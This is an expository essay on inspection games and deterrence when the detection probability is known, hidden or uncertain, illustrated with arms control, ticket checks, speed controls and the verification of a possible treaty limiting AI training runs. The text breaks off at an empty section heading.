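# Does uncertainty about detection deter cheating? Inspection games with a hidden detection capability

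## Inspection games when the detection probability is known

An inspection game is a mathematical model in which an inspector checks whether an inspectee follows a rule it has agreed to. The inspectee may gain by breaking the rule, and the inspector has too few staff or instruments to look everywhere all the time. Game theorists have used the model for arms control, tax audits, customs, pollution limits and ticket checks on trains. A newer possible use is for a treaty that would limit the training of AI systems.

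In most of these models, the inspectee knows the probability that a violation will be detected. Real inspectors can often keep this probability secret, and it is not obvious whether secrecy prevents more violations or fewer. The known-probability case is the benchmark, because secrecy helps only if it prevents more violations than the same inspector could prevent by disclosing the probability.

In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) distinguish inspection games from two related problems. In quality control, faults happen by accident and nobody tries to hide them. When a destroyer hunts a submarine, there is an opponent, but the submarine breaks no rule by hiding. An inspection game has both an opponent and a rule, and the inspector would rather see no violation than catch one. Avenhaus and Krieger describe this aim as deterrence "by the risk of early detection", a phrase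 from a 1972 document of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

An inspector can make two kinds of error. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, illustrate them with a plant manager who may save money by letting sewage run into a river. The inspector tests the water and must decide whether the manager has acted legally. He may raise a false alarm, accusing a manager who has done nothing wrong, or miss a violation, which Rothenstein and Zamir call an oversight. They use game theory instead of ordinary statistics because the manager chooses whether to break the law with the test in mind, whereas ordinary statistics treats the truth behind a measurement as a fact of nature.

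### When cheating stops paying

Suppose an undetected violation is worth 2 to the inspectee, a punished violation costs it 1, and compliance is worth 0. The units do not matter, only the proportions. If the inspectee expects punishment with probability P, cheating brings on average

2 × (1 − P) − 1 × P = 2 − 3P.

Cheating is worse than compliance once this falls below zero, which happens when P is above 2/3. At P = 0.5 a cheater gains 0.5 on average; at P = 0.8 it loses 0.4. The same steps with any gain and any loss give the deterrence threshold:

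P > gain / (gain + loss).

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives this condition for an arms-control treaty as an upper limit on the probability that a violation goes undetected. With the payoffs above, that limit is one in three. Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus (2001), in *Timely inspection and deterrence*, define inspections as deterring when the inspectee's expected payoff is lower from illegal behaviour than from legal behaviour.

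P in the formula is the probability that the inspector looks, the inspection raises an alarm and a penalty follows. If an inspection finds an existing violation 90 per cent of the time, and a penalty follows 90 per cent of correct alarms, then each inspection carries a 0.81 chance of punishment, and the inspector must check about 82 per cent of the time for P to reach 2/3. If inspections find only 60 per cent of violations, no inspection rate is high enough, because even constant checking leaves P at 0.6 or lower. Deterrence then requires a better detector, a heavier penalty or a smaller gain from cheating.

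False alarms raise the threshold, which is easy to overlook. Avenhaus adds a cost to the inspectee for each false alarm, such as the expense and embarrassment of an investigation. Compliance is then no longer worth 0 but slightly less, and the threshold becomes

detection probability > (gain + false-alarm cost × false-alarm probability) / (gain + loss).

If a false alarm lowers the inspectee's payoff by 0.5 and occurs with a probability of 10 per cent, the threshold rises from 0.667 to 0.683. This increase is small, but it grows with the false-alarm probability and the harm from a false accusation, because an inspectee that may be accused even if it complies has less to lose by cheating.

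### The game without an announcement

The threshold describes only the inspectee's decision, but the inspector has interests too, and inspections are costly. We set the inspector's payoff at 0 when the inspectee complies and nobody checks, −1 when the inspectee complies and the inspector checks, −5 for an undetected violation, and −2 for a detected one, which is still bad for the inspector because the agreement has failed. We assume for now that an inspection always finds a violation and that punishment always follows. Each cell below gives the inspector's payoff first, then the inspectee's.

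| | Inspectee complies | Inspectee cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector checks | −1, 0 | −2, −1 |
| Inspector does not check | 0, 0 | −5, 2 |

If both sides choose at the same time, no pair of fixed choices is stable. An inspector that expects compliance does not check, because checking is costly. An inspectee that expects no check cheats. The inspector then wants to check, and the inspectee goes back to complying. In the only equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by deviating alone, both sides choose at random.

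The inspector must check with probability 2/3, the deterrence threshold, so that the inspectee gets the same payoff from cheating as from complying. The inspectee must cheat just often enough that the inspector gets the same payoff whether or not it checks. If the inspectee cheats with probability q, the inspector's payoff is −1 − q from checking and −5q from not checking. These are equal at q = 1/4, which gives the inspector an average payoff of −1.25. The inspectee therefore cheats a quarter of the time, although its average payoff of 0 is no higher than if it always complied.

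The calculation of q does not use the inspectee's own payoffs. If the penalty for a caught violation triples from 1 to 3, the inspector needs to check only 40 per cent of the time, but the inspectee still cheats with probability 1/4 and the inspector's expected payoff is still −1.25. In this equilibrium, a harsher penalty reduces inspections without changing the amount of cheating.

### Inspector leadership

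The inspector can do better by announcing its inspection probability and committing to it before the inspectee chooses. This arrangement is called inspector leadership.

With the payoffs in the table, if the inspector announces a rate p below 2/3, the inspectee always cheats and the inspector's payoff is −5 + 3p. If the rate is 2/3 or more, the inspectee complies and the inspector pays only for its inspections, so its payoff is −p. The best rate to announce is therefore 2/3, which gives the inspector −0.67 instead of −1.25. The inspectee's payoff is still 0, and it no longer cheats.

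At exactly 2/3 the inspectee is indifferent between cheating and complying, so its compliance needs a justification. Maschler (1966) worked out the approach in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*. According to von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, Maschler postulated that an indifferent inspectee does what suits the inspector, and noted that the inspector could always announce a slightly higher rate. Von Stengel gives a later and tighter argument that compliance at the threshold is the only response consistent with equilibrium, since otherwise the inspector would always want to exceed the threshold by a still smaller amount. In practice a small margin is enough. An announced rate of 70 per cent is about 0.03 above 2/3, and a cheater then loses 0.1 on average.

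If the inspector announces a rate of 66 per cent, just below the threshold of 2/3, and keeps to it, the inspectee always cheats and the inspector's payoff drops to −3.02. An inspector that can check only half the time gets −3.5. A known rate cannot partly deter a single, calculating inspectee, which always complies above 2/3 and always cheats below it. An inspector safely above the threshold therefore has little to gain from hiding its rate, beyond some saving on inspections. An inspector below the threshold deters nothing by revealing its rate, so any doubt in the inspectee's mind could be an improvement.

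The inspector benefits from leadership only if it can commit to the strategy it announces. Once the inspectee has decided to comply, the inspector would save money by not inspecting, and an inspectee that foresees this will not believe the announcement. Von Stengel proposes a "roulette wheel", a random device that decides with a verifiable probability whether an inspection takes place, and suggests that a treaty could set an overall inspection frequency using a public device of this sort. The inspectee cannot make a similar commitment because, according to Maschler's abstract, it has already given its promise and cannot openly threaten to break it.

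### From Dresher to von Stengel

The idea grew out of the nuclear test-ban debates. According to Avenhaus, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned game-theoretic studies of inspection in the early 1960s. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962), working at the RAND Corporation, modeled an inspector with a fixed number of inspections to use over a fixed period or a fixed series of events, such as seismic tremors that might be hidden nuclear tests. His game was zero-sum, so whatever one side lost the other side won. Maschler dropped that assumption and let the inspector announce its strategy. The second change depends on the first, because in a zero-sum game an inspector gains nothing by announcing its optimal strategy. Announcing it helps only where both sides would rather avoid some outcome, such as a violation that is exposed and punished.

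Later work brought in measurement error. According to Avenhaus, Canty, Kilgour and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, the need to account for nuclear material required models to include statistical decision theory. From 1985, new agreements on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons gave modelers new problems, as did what many saw as failures of the non-proliferation system in Iraq and North Korea. Avenhaus and Canty (1996), in *Inspector Leadership*, objected to zero-sum models because both players want to avoid false alarms and because a theory of inspection should include the option of legal behavior, which inspectees choose in the vast majority of real cases. They proposed a class of games in which the inspector announces its verification strategy. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, a survey for the *Handbook of Game Theory*,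 made leadership one of the central concepts of the field.

Von Stengel's own contribution returns to Dresher's limited budget and shows a weakness in treating inspection as an announced rate. In his game the inspectee sees each inspection as it happens and can count how many remain. Take three periods, two inspections and one possible violation, with the usual payoffs of 2 and −1 for the inspectee. The inspection rate of 2/3 fails to deter cheating, though it ought to be enough, because the inspectee can wait. Von Stengel's formula gives a probability of 0.53 that the inspector checks in the first period, and the inspectee can then expect 0.42 from the game, compared with 0 from complying throughout. Even under leadership the inspectee complies only while inspections remain, so if the inspector uses up both early, it cheats in the last period without risk.

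If the inspections are instead what Rothenstein and Zamir call silent, the inspectee does not learn of an inspection unless it leads to an alarm. The inspector picks two of the three periods at random. Whichever period the inspectee chooses, the chance of detection is 2/3, and the inspectee's expected gain falls from 0.42 to 0. The budget is the same in both versions, and the rate and method are public in both. The only difference is that the inspectee can no longer see which checks have already happened.

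People can sometimes tell when an inspection is coming, even if it is meant to be secret. Avenhaus describes a complaint by the city treasurer of Munich in 1997 that ticket inspectors on public transport brought in only about half of what they cost. The inspection rate that makes passengers indifferent between paying and dodging is the fare divided by the fine, and Avenhaus notes that the actual rate in Munich was close to this. At the equilibrium, fines should have just covered the cost of inspection, but they did not. Avenhaus suggests that one likely reason, which he did not measure, is that regular fare-dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could start checking, so the inspections were not random to them.

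### Announcing a detector that makes mistakes

In some inspection games, the inspector decides at random whether to look. Many verification systems instead monitor all the time with instruments that sometimes err, and the inspector's main choice is how sensitive to make the alarm. With a more sensitive alarm, the inspector catches more violations but also accuses more innocent parties.

Avenhaus treats this case too. In his first version the inspector decides only whether to verify at all, at a fixed false-alarm probability, and makes no announcement. As before, steady compliance is not an equilibrium, because an inspector facing a compliant inspectee would rather switch the system off and avoid false alarms. In his second version the inspector always verifies, chooses the false-alarm probability and credibly announces it. The inspector's best choice is the lowest false-alarm probability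 that still deters cheating, and the inspectee complies.

To see the size of the effect, suppose a false alarm costs the inspector 1 and the inspectee 0.5, inspection is otherwise free, and a violation costs the inspector 5 if undetected and 2 if detected, as before. Suppose also that the detection probability is the eighth root of the false-alarm probability, an invented trade-off curve on which a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent gives 56 per cent detection and a rate of 10 per cent gives 75 per cent. Without an announcement, and with the false-alarm rate fixed at 5 per cent, the inspectee cheats about 2.4 per cent of the time and the inspector's average payoff is −0.12. With an announcement, the inspector sets the false-alarm rate at about 4.2 per cent, which gives 67.4 per cent detection. The inspectee then complies, and the inspector's average payoff is −0.04.

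This form of leadership requires the inspector to publish more than a frequency. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992), the inspector announces before the game starts which ranges of observations will raise an alarm. Knowing this, the inspectee decides whether to cheat and, if so, how to spread the violation over time. Avenhaus and Okada write that various international safeguards systems follow this principle.

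Their mathematics also determines which detection probability matters. Some forms of violation are easier to detect than others, and since the inspectee knows the procedure, it will choose the form that is least likely to be detected. The inspector therefore has to judge each procedure by its detection probability against that form, not by its average over typical violations, and choose the procedure with the best worst case. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of clumsy violations but only 50 per cent of those by an informed evader, a cheater who knows the detector's method, features and threshold. Once the procedure is public, its detection probability is 50 per cent, and a cheater expects to gain 0.5.

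### A classifier for AI training

The treaty on AI training is a harder case than ticket checks because the same chips can be used for both training and inference. Training adjusts a model's internal parameters on large amounts of data, while inference runs the finished model to answer requests. If a treaty caps training but permits inference, inspectors need a way to tell from outside what a data centre's chips are doing, preferably without reading the operator's code.

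A workload classifier is a program that uses power draw, telemetry or similar signals to decide whether AI chips are training a model or doing something else. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list classification among several ways to check that known chips are not part of a large training run. Another is to re-run a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. Assuming that the cheater is a well-resourced state, they judge that classification from non-invasive measures such as power consumption is likely to be difficult. They think it might become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, which would supply correctly labelled examples of the operator's real workloads. They regard a physical limit on the data flowing in and out of groups of chips as more promising. For the present question,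 such a limit also has the advantage that it does not depend on what the operator knows about it.

In this game, a missed violation is a training run that passes as inference, and a false alarm is lawful inference that the classifier flags as training. If the classifier reads every chip all the time, the inspector doesn't need to choose at random what to inspect. Deterrence then depends entirely on the classifier's probability of detecting violations by a state that is trying to avoid detection, and on whether a penalty follows. With the payoffs above, if every correct alarm leads to a penalty, the classifier needs to catch two in three disguised training runs to deter cheating. If only 80 per cent of correct alarms lead to a penalty, it needs to catch five in six.

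The designers of such a classifier have to decide what to publish. Operators need to know which workloads are safe to run. Other governments will want to test the program before they act on its alarms, and the inspector can gain from leadership only if the inspectee believes its announcements. But every published detail helps an informed evader. An inspector can hide three different things, and the choice is clearer when they are considered separately.

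| What the inspector hides | What the inspectee still knows | Example under a training treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Secret draw: which site or time it checks | The inspection rate and the method | Which data centres receive a visit this month |
| Hidden rate: the detection probability itself | That checks take place, and possibly how they work | The classifier's error rates on test workloads |
| Hidden criteria: the features and thresholds in use | That a classifier is running, and possibly how often it is right | Which signals the program reads and where the alarm threshold lies |

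A secret draw is part of the classical theory and is compatible with leadership. Every result above that relies on random inspection assumes one. Rothenstein and Zamir show that it is indispensable, because the operator would violate just after the inspection if it always came at a fixed moment. The draw does not have to stay secret for long. If the inspector published its past draws after the treaty period ended, others could confirm that it had kept to its rate.

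An inspector that hides its detection rate gives up its role as leader in the game, because it cannot publicly commit to a rate it does not disclose. The inspectee has to estimate the rate, and deterrence depends on that estimate and on how the inspectee responds to its uncertainty.

An inspector can publish the detection rate but keep the criteria secret, for example by announcing that the classifier caught 80 per cent of disguised training runs in a blind trial. The inspectee then knows the odds of detection but not how to lower them. It is hard to publish the criteria and keep the rate secret, because an inspectee that has the features and the threshold can run the classifier on its own workloads and soon measure the rate.

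## An unknown detection rate and a cheater who averages

Economists usually assume that an inspectee that does not know the detection rate assigns a probability to each possible rate, works out the payoff from cheating at each one, and averages these payoffs, weighted by those probabilities. For such an inspectee, uncertainty about the rate makes no difference in a single decision, and it favours the cheater when a violation has to pass many checks.

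### Only the average matters in a single decision

With the usual payoffs, cheating brings 2 − 3p when the probability of punishment is p. Suppose the inspectee thinks that p is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9. Cheating would bring 1.1 in the first case and −0.7 in the second, so the inspectee expects 0.2, the same as with a known rate of 0.6, halfway between the two.

This is true of any beliefs. Let the inspectee consider the rates p1, p2 and so on, and give them the weights w1, w2 and so on, which add up to 1. Its expected payoff from cheating is

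w1(2 − 3p1) + w2(2 − 3p2) + … = 2 − 3(w1p1 + w2p2 + …) = 2 − 3 × average p.

For other gains and losses, the expected payoff from cheating is gain − (gain + loss) × average p. The inspectee cheats if its average guess of p is below the deterrence threshold, here 2/3, however widely its guesses are spread. The spread doesn't matter because the payoff falls in a straight line as p rises. A ten-point rise in the detection rate lowers the payoff by 0.3, whether the rate goes from 10 to 20 per cent or from 80 to 90, so the chance that the rate is ten points higher than expected exactly offsets an equal chance that it is ten points lower.

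An inspectee that dreads punishment has a larger loss in the formula and therefore a lower threshold, but it still compares that threshold with the average detection rate.

If the inspectee is unsure of both the detection probability and the follow-through probability (the chance that a correct alarm leads to a penalty), it has to average the product of the two. Suppose it thinks each is equally likely to be 0.6 or 1. If the two are independent, the average chance of punishment is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and cheating is just worthwhile. If a treaty body with good detectors is also one that governments believe, so that the two are high or low together, the average is (0.36 + 1) / 2 = 0.68, and cheating is not worthwhile.

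The average in the formula is the inspectee's own estimate of the detection rate, which may be wrong. An inspector with a true rate of 0.5 deters an inspectee that expects 0.7, but would not if the two numbers were swapped. Secrecy can affect this kind of cheater only by changing its estimate.

Estimates may also differ from one inspectee to the next. Bebchuk and Kaplow (1992), in *Optimal Sanctions When Individuals Are Imperfectly Informed About the Probability of Apprehension*, assume that half of people overestimate the true probability and half underestimate it by the same amount. With a true rate of 0.6 and an error of 0.1, half the inspectees estimate 0.7 and comply, while the others estimate 0.5 and cheat. If the inspector published the rate, all of them would cheat. With a true rate of 0.7, the same error makes half of them cheat, although publishing the rate would have deterred them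 all. Differing estimates therefore help an inspector whose detection rate is slightly below the threshold and hurt one whose rate is slightly above it. The benefit is greater with thousands of taxpayers than with a handful of states, where deterring half may leave out the one state that matters. It also depends on people taking their estimates at face value. Inspectees that knew their estimates were noisy would adjust them towards what they believed before, and the estimates would differ less.

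Bebchuk and Kaplow conclude that deterrence is more exposed to misjudgment when it relies on rare detection and severe penalties. A fine of 500 with a 2 per cent chance of punishment and a fine of 100 with a 10 per cent chance both cost an offender 10 on average. If people misjudge the chance by one percentage point, they expect to pay 5 or 15 under the heavy fine, and 9 or 11 under the light one. With the usual penalty of 1 and a true detection rate of 70 per cent, an error of three points leaves every estimate above the threshold of 66.7 per cent. If the treaty raised the penalty to 38, the threshold would fall to 5 per cent, and the inspector might feel safe with a true rate of 7 per cent. The same error would then lead half the inspectees to estimate the rate at 4 per cent and cheat. Bebchuk and Kaplow leave it to empirical research to determine whether errors stay this large when the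 probability is small.

### A violation that has to pass many checks

Many violations last long enough to be checked more than once. A disguised training run might take 20 weeks, with a classifier examining the data centre once a week. Suppose that each check independently catches the run with probability p, and that one detection ends the run and brings the penalty. The run then escapes all n checks with probability (1 − p)^n.

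If the inspectee knows that p is 0.1, the run escapes all 20 checks with probability 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. The inspector catches it 88 per cent of the time, well above the threshold, and a cheater loses 0.64 on average.

Now suppose the inspectee does not know whether the classifier can recognise its disguise at all. It thinks p is either 0 or 0.2, with equal odds, and stays the same for the whole run. The average is still 0.1. If p is 0, the run always escapes. If p is 0.2, it escapes with probability 0.8^20, about 1 per cent. Averaged over the two cases, the inspector catches the run only 49 per cent of the time, and cheating now brings 0.52 on average.

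The average of (1 − p)^n is always at least as large as the same expression at the average p, because the curve bends upwards. Mathematicians call this Jensen's inequality. With two checks the gap can be written exactly:

average of (1 − p)² = (1 − average p)² + variance of p.

In the example the variance is 0.01, so the chance of escaping two checks is 0.82, barely higher than the 0.81 without uncertainty. The chance of escaping 20 checks is 0.51 instead of 0.12. For a violation of this kind, uncertainty that leaves the average detection rate unchanged never helps the inspector, whether the inspector's actual rate is high or low.

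How much uncertainty weakens deterrence depends on the probability the inspectee assigns to a very low detection rate. The average detection rate is 0.1 per check in all the cases below.

| The inspectee's belief about the rate per check | Chance that 20 checks catch the violation | Cheater's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.1 | 88% | −0.64 |
| 0.05 or 0.15, fixed for the whole run | 80% | −0.40 |
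| Anywhere from 0 to 0.2, all equally likely, fixed | 76% | −0.29 |
| 0.02 or 0.18, fixed | 66% | +0.03 |
| 0 or 0.2, fixed | 49% | +0.52 |
| 0 or 0.2, redrawn at every check | 88% | −0.64 |

Deterrence survives moderate doubt about the detection rate. It fails when the inspectee thinks there is a good chance that the detector can't catch, or can barely catch, the violation it plans, and extra checks don't fix this. With a known rate of 0.1 per check, 200 checks catch practically every violation. If the rate is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, they catch only about half, because a classifier that can't detect the disguise will miss it on every check. If the inspectee believes with probability b that the detector can't catch it, its estimated chance of being caught can't exceed 1 − b, however many checks there are. With the usual payoffs, deterrence is possible only if b is below one in three.

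The last row shows that the damage comes from uncertainty that persists from one check to the next. If the rate is drawn afresh before every check, the run escapes each one with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, and the chance of escaping all 20 is 0.9^20 again. An inspector could redraw the rate by choosing at random each week between two classifiers with different weaknesses, even if one of them were useless against the disguise in question. The inspector would need to keep only the weekly choice secret, even if the cheater knew about the arrangement.

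A fixed rate is the more natural assumption for a workload classifier, because a program either detects a given disguise or does not, and this changes only when somebody changes the program. An inspector that knows its rate is about 0.1 per check would then do better to prove it than to leave the inspectee guessing between 0 and 0.2. The calculation also understates the cheater's advantage, because a cheater that can stop partway learns from every check it passes. It is much like the person in *Bayesian Dissuasion with Bandit Exploration* (D'Antoni, Lehrer and colleagues, 2024), who learns how rewarding an action is by trying it.

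The result depends on the first detection ending the violation. If the inspector instead imposed a fine for each detection and let the violation continue, as with a driver who collects speeding tickets, the expected total fine would be the number of checks times the average detection rate times the fine per detection. The payoff would again be a straight line in p, so only the average rate would matter.

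### Hiding where the inspector looks

An inspector whose detection rate is well known can still choose its sites by a secret draw. Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, asked whether this secrecy is always right, using the example of whether police should tell drivers where they are posted.

In his model there are Z miles of road and G police officers, each of whom can watch one mile. Speeding is worth V per mile to a driver and the fine is K. If the police post themselves at random and say nothing, the chance of a fine on any mile is G/Z, and drivers speed everywhere if KG/Z is less than V. If the police announce their positions, drivers obey on those G miles, provided that K is greater than V, and speed on all the others. Announcing is therefore better when

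KG/Z < V < K,

and secrecy is better when KG/Z is greater than V.

In the running example V is 2 and K is 3, because a punished cheater ends up with 2 − 3 = −1. Under the condition, an inspector should therefore announce its targets if it can cover less than two thirds of the sites. Suppose that each site has its own operator and that an inspection always finds a violation. If the inspector can cover 40 per cent of the sites and keeps the choice secret, every operator cheats and expects 0.8. If it names the sites it will visit, the 40 per cent of operators at those sites comply. If the inspector can cover 70 per cent, secrecy deters everyone, because a cheater expects −0.1, whereas if it names the sites, the other 30 per cent of operators know they are safe.

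An inspector with thin coverage can do better than announce its exact positions. In the more general version of the model, Lazear lets the police name a longer stretch of road than they can watch and post themselves at random along it. He notes that the California Highway Patrol did this on the July 4 weekend of 2004, when it announced on television that it was targeting drunk drivers on the 250 miles of Interstate 80 between San Francisco and the Nevada border. Similarly, an inspector that can cover 40 per cent of the sites can publish a list of 60 per cent and inspect a random two thirds of the list. Each listed operator then faces a 2/3 chance of inspection and complies.

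| Policy | Operators deterred when the inspector can cover 40% of sites | Operators deterred when it can cover 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all targets secret | None | All |
| Name the exact targets | 40% | 70% |
| Publish a list and draw targets from it at random | 60% | All, with every site on the list |

The best length of the list is the coverage divided by the deterrence threshold, up to the full number of sites. Imperfect inspections shorten the list. If an inspection finds 90 per cent of violations, the list can hold 54 per cent of the sites.

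When operators differ in how much they would gain from cheating, the choice between naming the items to be checked and keeping them secret depends on how the gains are distributed. Lazear gives an example with 100 items, of which an inspector can check 10, a penalty of 0.5 and gains between 0 and 1. (His items are exam topics, and the gain is the effort a student saves by not learning one.) If most gains are large, with a density that rises in a straight line from zero, naming the 10 items secures compliance on an average of 2.5 items, while secrecy secures it on 0.25. If most gains are small, with a density that falls in a straight line to zero, the averages are 7.5 with naming and 9.75 with secrecy. The abstract of the published version, *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), states the rule in terms of costs and recommends concentrating incentives on those for whom the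 required action is costly.

Lazear also found that a tax authority with few auditors deters more fraud by announcing which items it will audit, but collects more money by staying silent, because everyone then cheats and some pay the fine. If V is the tax due on each item, then with our payoffs and 40 per cent coverage the authority collects 1.2 per item by staying silent and 0.8 by announcing. A treaty inspectorate that had to justify its budget by the violations it exposed would have the same reason to prefer secrecy, even though secrecy would deter nobody.

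Drivers in this model know the number of police. If they did not, the averaging result would apply, and they would act on the expected share of roads under watch. Hernández and Neeman (2022), in *How Bayesian Persuasion Can Help Reduce Illegal Parking*, assume that drivers average in this way and ask what a city can gain by sending them messages. In their example, a driver parks illegally if she puts the chance of a fine below one third, and an inspector is nearby a quarter of the time. If the city says nothing, she always parks illegally. If it truthfully tells her whether an inspector is near, it deters her a quarter of the time. It deters her three quarters of the time if it warns her of a high risk whenever an inspector is near and two thirds of the time when none is. The chance of a fine after a warning is then exactly one third, which is just enough to deter her.

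With 40 per cent coverage and a threshold of 2/3, the same scheme deters 60 per cent of the time, as the published list does. In both, the average risk has to stay at 40 per cent, so the inspector can raise the risk an operator sees in some cases only by admitting that it is low in others. Hernández and Neeman prove that messages add nothing to a good allocation of inspections if the inspector's capacity is fixed and everyone knows it. Messages help when capacity varies, for instance because inspectors are sometimes unavailable. The inspector also has to keep its promise about how often it sends the reassuring message, and operators have to believe that it does. Hernández and Neeman think this is reasonable for a city, since the press would expose it if it cheated. An international inspectorate that sent its messages to governments in confidence would have no such check.

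### Random crackdowns

*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) drops the restriction that sites off the list receive no inspections. In its model, each person has a private benefit x from committing an offence, and police check that person with probability p and impose a penalty T. The person offends if x is greater than pT. The police cannot see x but know how it is distributed, so they can predict the share of offenders at each level of checking. They may check everyone equally or divide people into groups, and they tell each group in advance how intensively they will check it. A crackdown is more intensive checking of an arbitrarily chosen group.

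An earlier version, *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* by Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), illustrates the idea with 100 citizens and enough police to check 50. Half the citizens never offend, and the other half offend unless they are certain the police will catch them. If the police choose at random, everyone faces even odds and 50 people offend. If they check all the brown-eyed citizens, who make up half the population, and ignore the blue-eyed, only the 25 blue-eyed citizens who are inclined to offend do so. Eye colour is unrelated to crime in the example and only gives the police a way to divide people who otherwise look alike.

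In general, the best policy never needs more than two levels of checking. Plotted against the level of checking, the share of offenders is a falling curve. Dividing people between two levels gives a point on the straight line joining two points of the curve. Where the curve lies above such a line, a split produces fewer offenders than equal checking for the same resources. If each extra check deters fewer people than the last, the curve lies below every such line and equal checking is best. A third level cannot help, because two points are enough to reach the lowest available line.

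Suppose that half the operators gain only 0.25 from an undetected violation, so that a detection risk of 1/5 deters them, while the other half have the usual gain of 2 and a threshold of 2/3. The inspector cannot tell them apart and can check 40 per cent of the sites. Checking all sites with equal probability deters only the operators with small gains, who are 50 per cent of the total. Lazear's list, which checks 60 per cent of the sites with probability 2/3 and the rest not at all, deters everyone on it, or 60 per cent of the total. The best policy checks 43 per cent of the sites with probability 2/3 and the others with probability 1/5. It deters all the operators at the more heavily checked sites and half of those at the others, 71 per cent in all.

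It is uncertain whether real enforcement has the bulge that makes concentration worthwhile. Hernández and Neeman point to two police experiments. In Kansas City in 1974, doubling patrols had virtually no statistically significant effect on street crime. Two decades later in Minneapolis, researchers doubled patrols only at crime hot spots, and total crime there fell by 6 to 13 per cent. These results fit the idea that enforcement does little until it reaches a certain strength, but a study of small areas is also more likely than a city-wide study to detect an effect.

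### The Belgian speed controls

Eeckhout and colleagues tested their theory on police records from the province of Eastern Flanders for 2000 to 2003, which covered about 6.5 million cars and 206,146 tickets. The police announced some of their radar controls in newspapers, on the radio and online, and ran others unannounced. Each announcement named a section of motorway and a six-hour window, but not the direction of traffic, the exact position of the radar or how long it would run. The police usually hid the radar. They fixed the announcement schedule at least a month ahead and rotated it in a fairly mechanical way, so the announcements did not depend on the weather or the traffic.

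The researchers estimated the chance that a driver passed a working radar from the hours it ran and the directions it could face. During an announced control, the chance was about 20 per cent on the A10 motorway and 24 per cent on the A14, compared with 0.8 and 1.7 per cent otherwise. They then compared speeding in the two conditions, with and without adjustment for traffic, weekday, month and holidays. Announcements reduced the share of drivers speeding by 5 to 16 per cent on the A10, 8 to 19 per cent on the A14 and 2 to 9 per cent on the shorter R4. On the A10, announcements raised the chance of passing a working radar more than twentyfold, but the share of drivers speeding fell from about 3 per cent to between 2.6 and 2.9 per cent, so most of those who would have sped still did.

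The pattern of police activity matches the theory better than one might expect. The number of tickets the police could issue more than doubled, from 33,951 in 2000 to 78,136 in 2002. The theory predicts that extra resources widen the crackdown without changing the two levels of checking. The share of all possible time slots with an announced control rose from 1.2 to 6.2 per cent, while the chance of a check during a control stayed roughly the same. The prediction of exactly two levels holds only approximately, because roads without an announcement had a slightly lower chance of a check when there was an announcement elsewhere, a statistically significant difference. The theory also predicts that the police would write more tickets per driver during crackdowns. The researchers acknowledge that this is a weak test, because it would fail only if drivers became about ten times less likely to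 speed.

Eeckhout and colleagues describe an older view among criminologists that a crackdown works as a bluff, because a show of force leads people to overestimate the risk at other times. On this view, the police should leave drivers in as much doubt as possible. Announcements might also remind drivers of radar in general, but then speeding should have fallen on the other roads too, and it did not. This is evidence against a spillover on the same day, but it is weak evidence about a bluff that builds up over months. The police never hid the overall level of enforcement from drivers while keeping everything else the same, so the data can be used to compare a high expected risk with a low one, but not to find the effect of a hidden rate.

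### When the violation can move

These results assume that the inspector carries out the checks it announces, as in the leadership games of section 1, and that the people in each group know how intensively it checks them. They also assume that nobody can easily move from the crackdown group to the other. Citizens cannot change their eye colour. Belgian drivers could have taken country roads, but Eeckhout and colleagues argue that this would have lost them more time than slowing down, which they estimate added about three minutes over a 40-kilometre section.

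A treaty on AI training may fail this last requirement. Suppose ten states have one large data centre each and the inspector can visit four. If it publishes a list of six centres and draws its four visits from that list, it deters six states. Now suppose one state has all ten centres and wants to carry out a single forbidden run. It reads the list, uses one of the other four centres, and gains 2 at no risk. If the inspector had kept its targets secret, the state would still have cheated, because a risk of 0.4 is too low to deter it, but its expected gain would have been only 0.8 and the inspector would have caught it four times in ten. With seven visits, secrecy deters this state, but publishing the exact targets does not. When a violation can move between sites, the inspector should therefore keep its targets secret at any level of coverage. Lazear's case for announcing targets applies only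 between operators that cannot shift the work elsewhere.

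## An unknown detection rate and a cheater who fears the worst

The inspectees in section 2 replaced an unknown detection rate with their average guess. Many people instead avoid a bet when they do not know the odds, even if they would take another bet whose known odds are no better than their average guess. An inspectee like this may refrain from a violation that it would commit if it knew the detection rate.

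### Ellsberg's urns

Daniel Ellsberg made this pattern famous in 1961. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) quotes his example from a 1985 article by Einhorn and Hogarth. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls. Another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. A player names a colour, draws a ball and wins $100 if the colour is right. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but for either colour they would rather draw from the urn with the known mixture.

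No probabilities can explain this choice. Someone who prefers to bet on red from the known urn must think the chance of red in the other urn is below one half. The same person also prefers to bet on black from the known urn, so they must think the chance of black in the other urn is below one half too. The two chances would then add up to less than 1, which is impossible.

*On rereading Savage* (2021) describes Ellsberg's second example, which uses only one urn, holding 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. People tend to prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, which suggests that they expect fewer than 30 black balls. But they also tend to prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow", which suggests that they expect more than 30 black balls. In both cases they choose the bet for which they know the number of winning balls.

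Economists call this kind of uncertainty ambiguity, and the tendency to avoid it ambiguity aversion. Einhorn and Hogarth argue that examples with urns and coins hide how rarely people know the exact process behind real events. A detection rate usually resembles the urn with the unknown mixture. A cheater betting that the inspector will miss the violation may know only that the detection rate lies between two numbers.

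### The worst case and the best case

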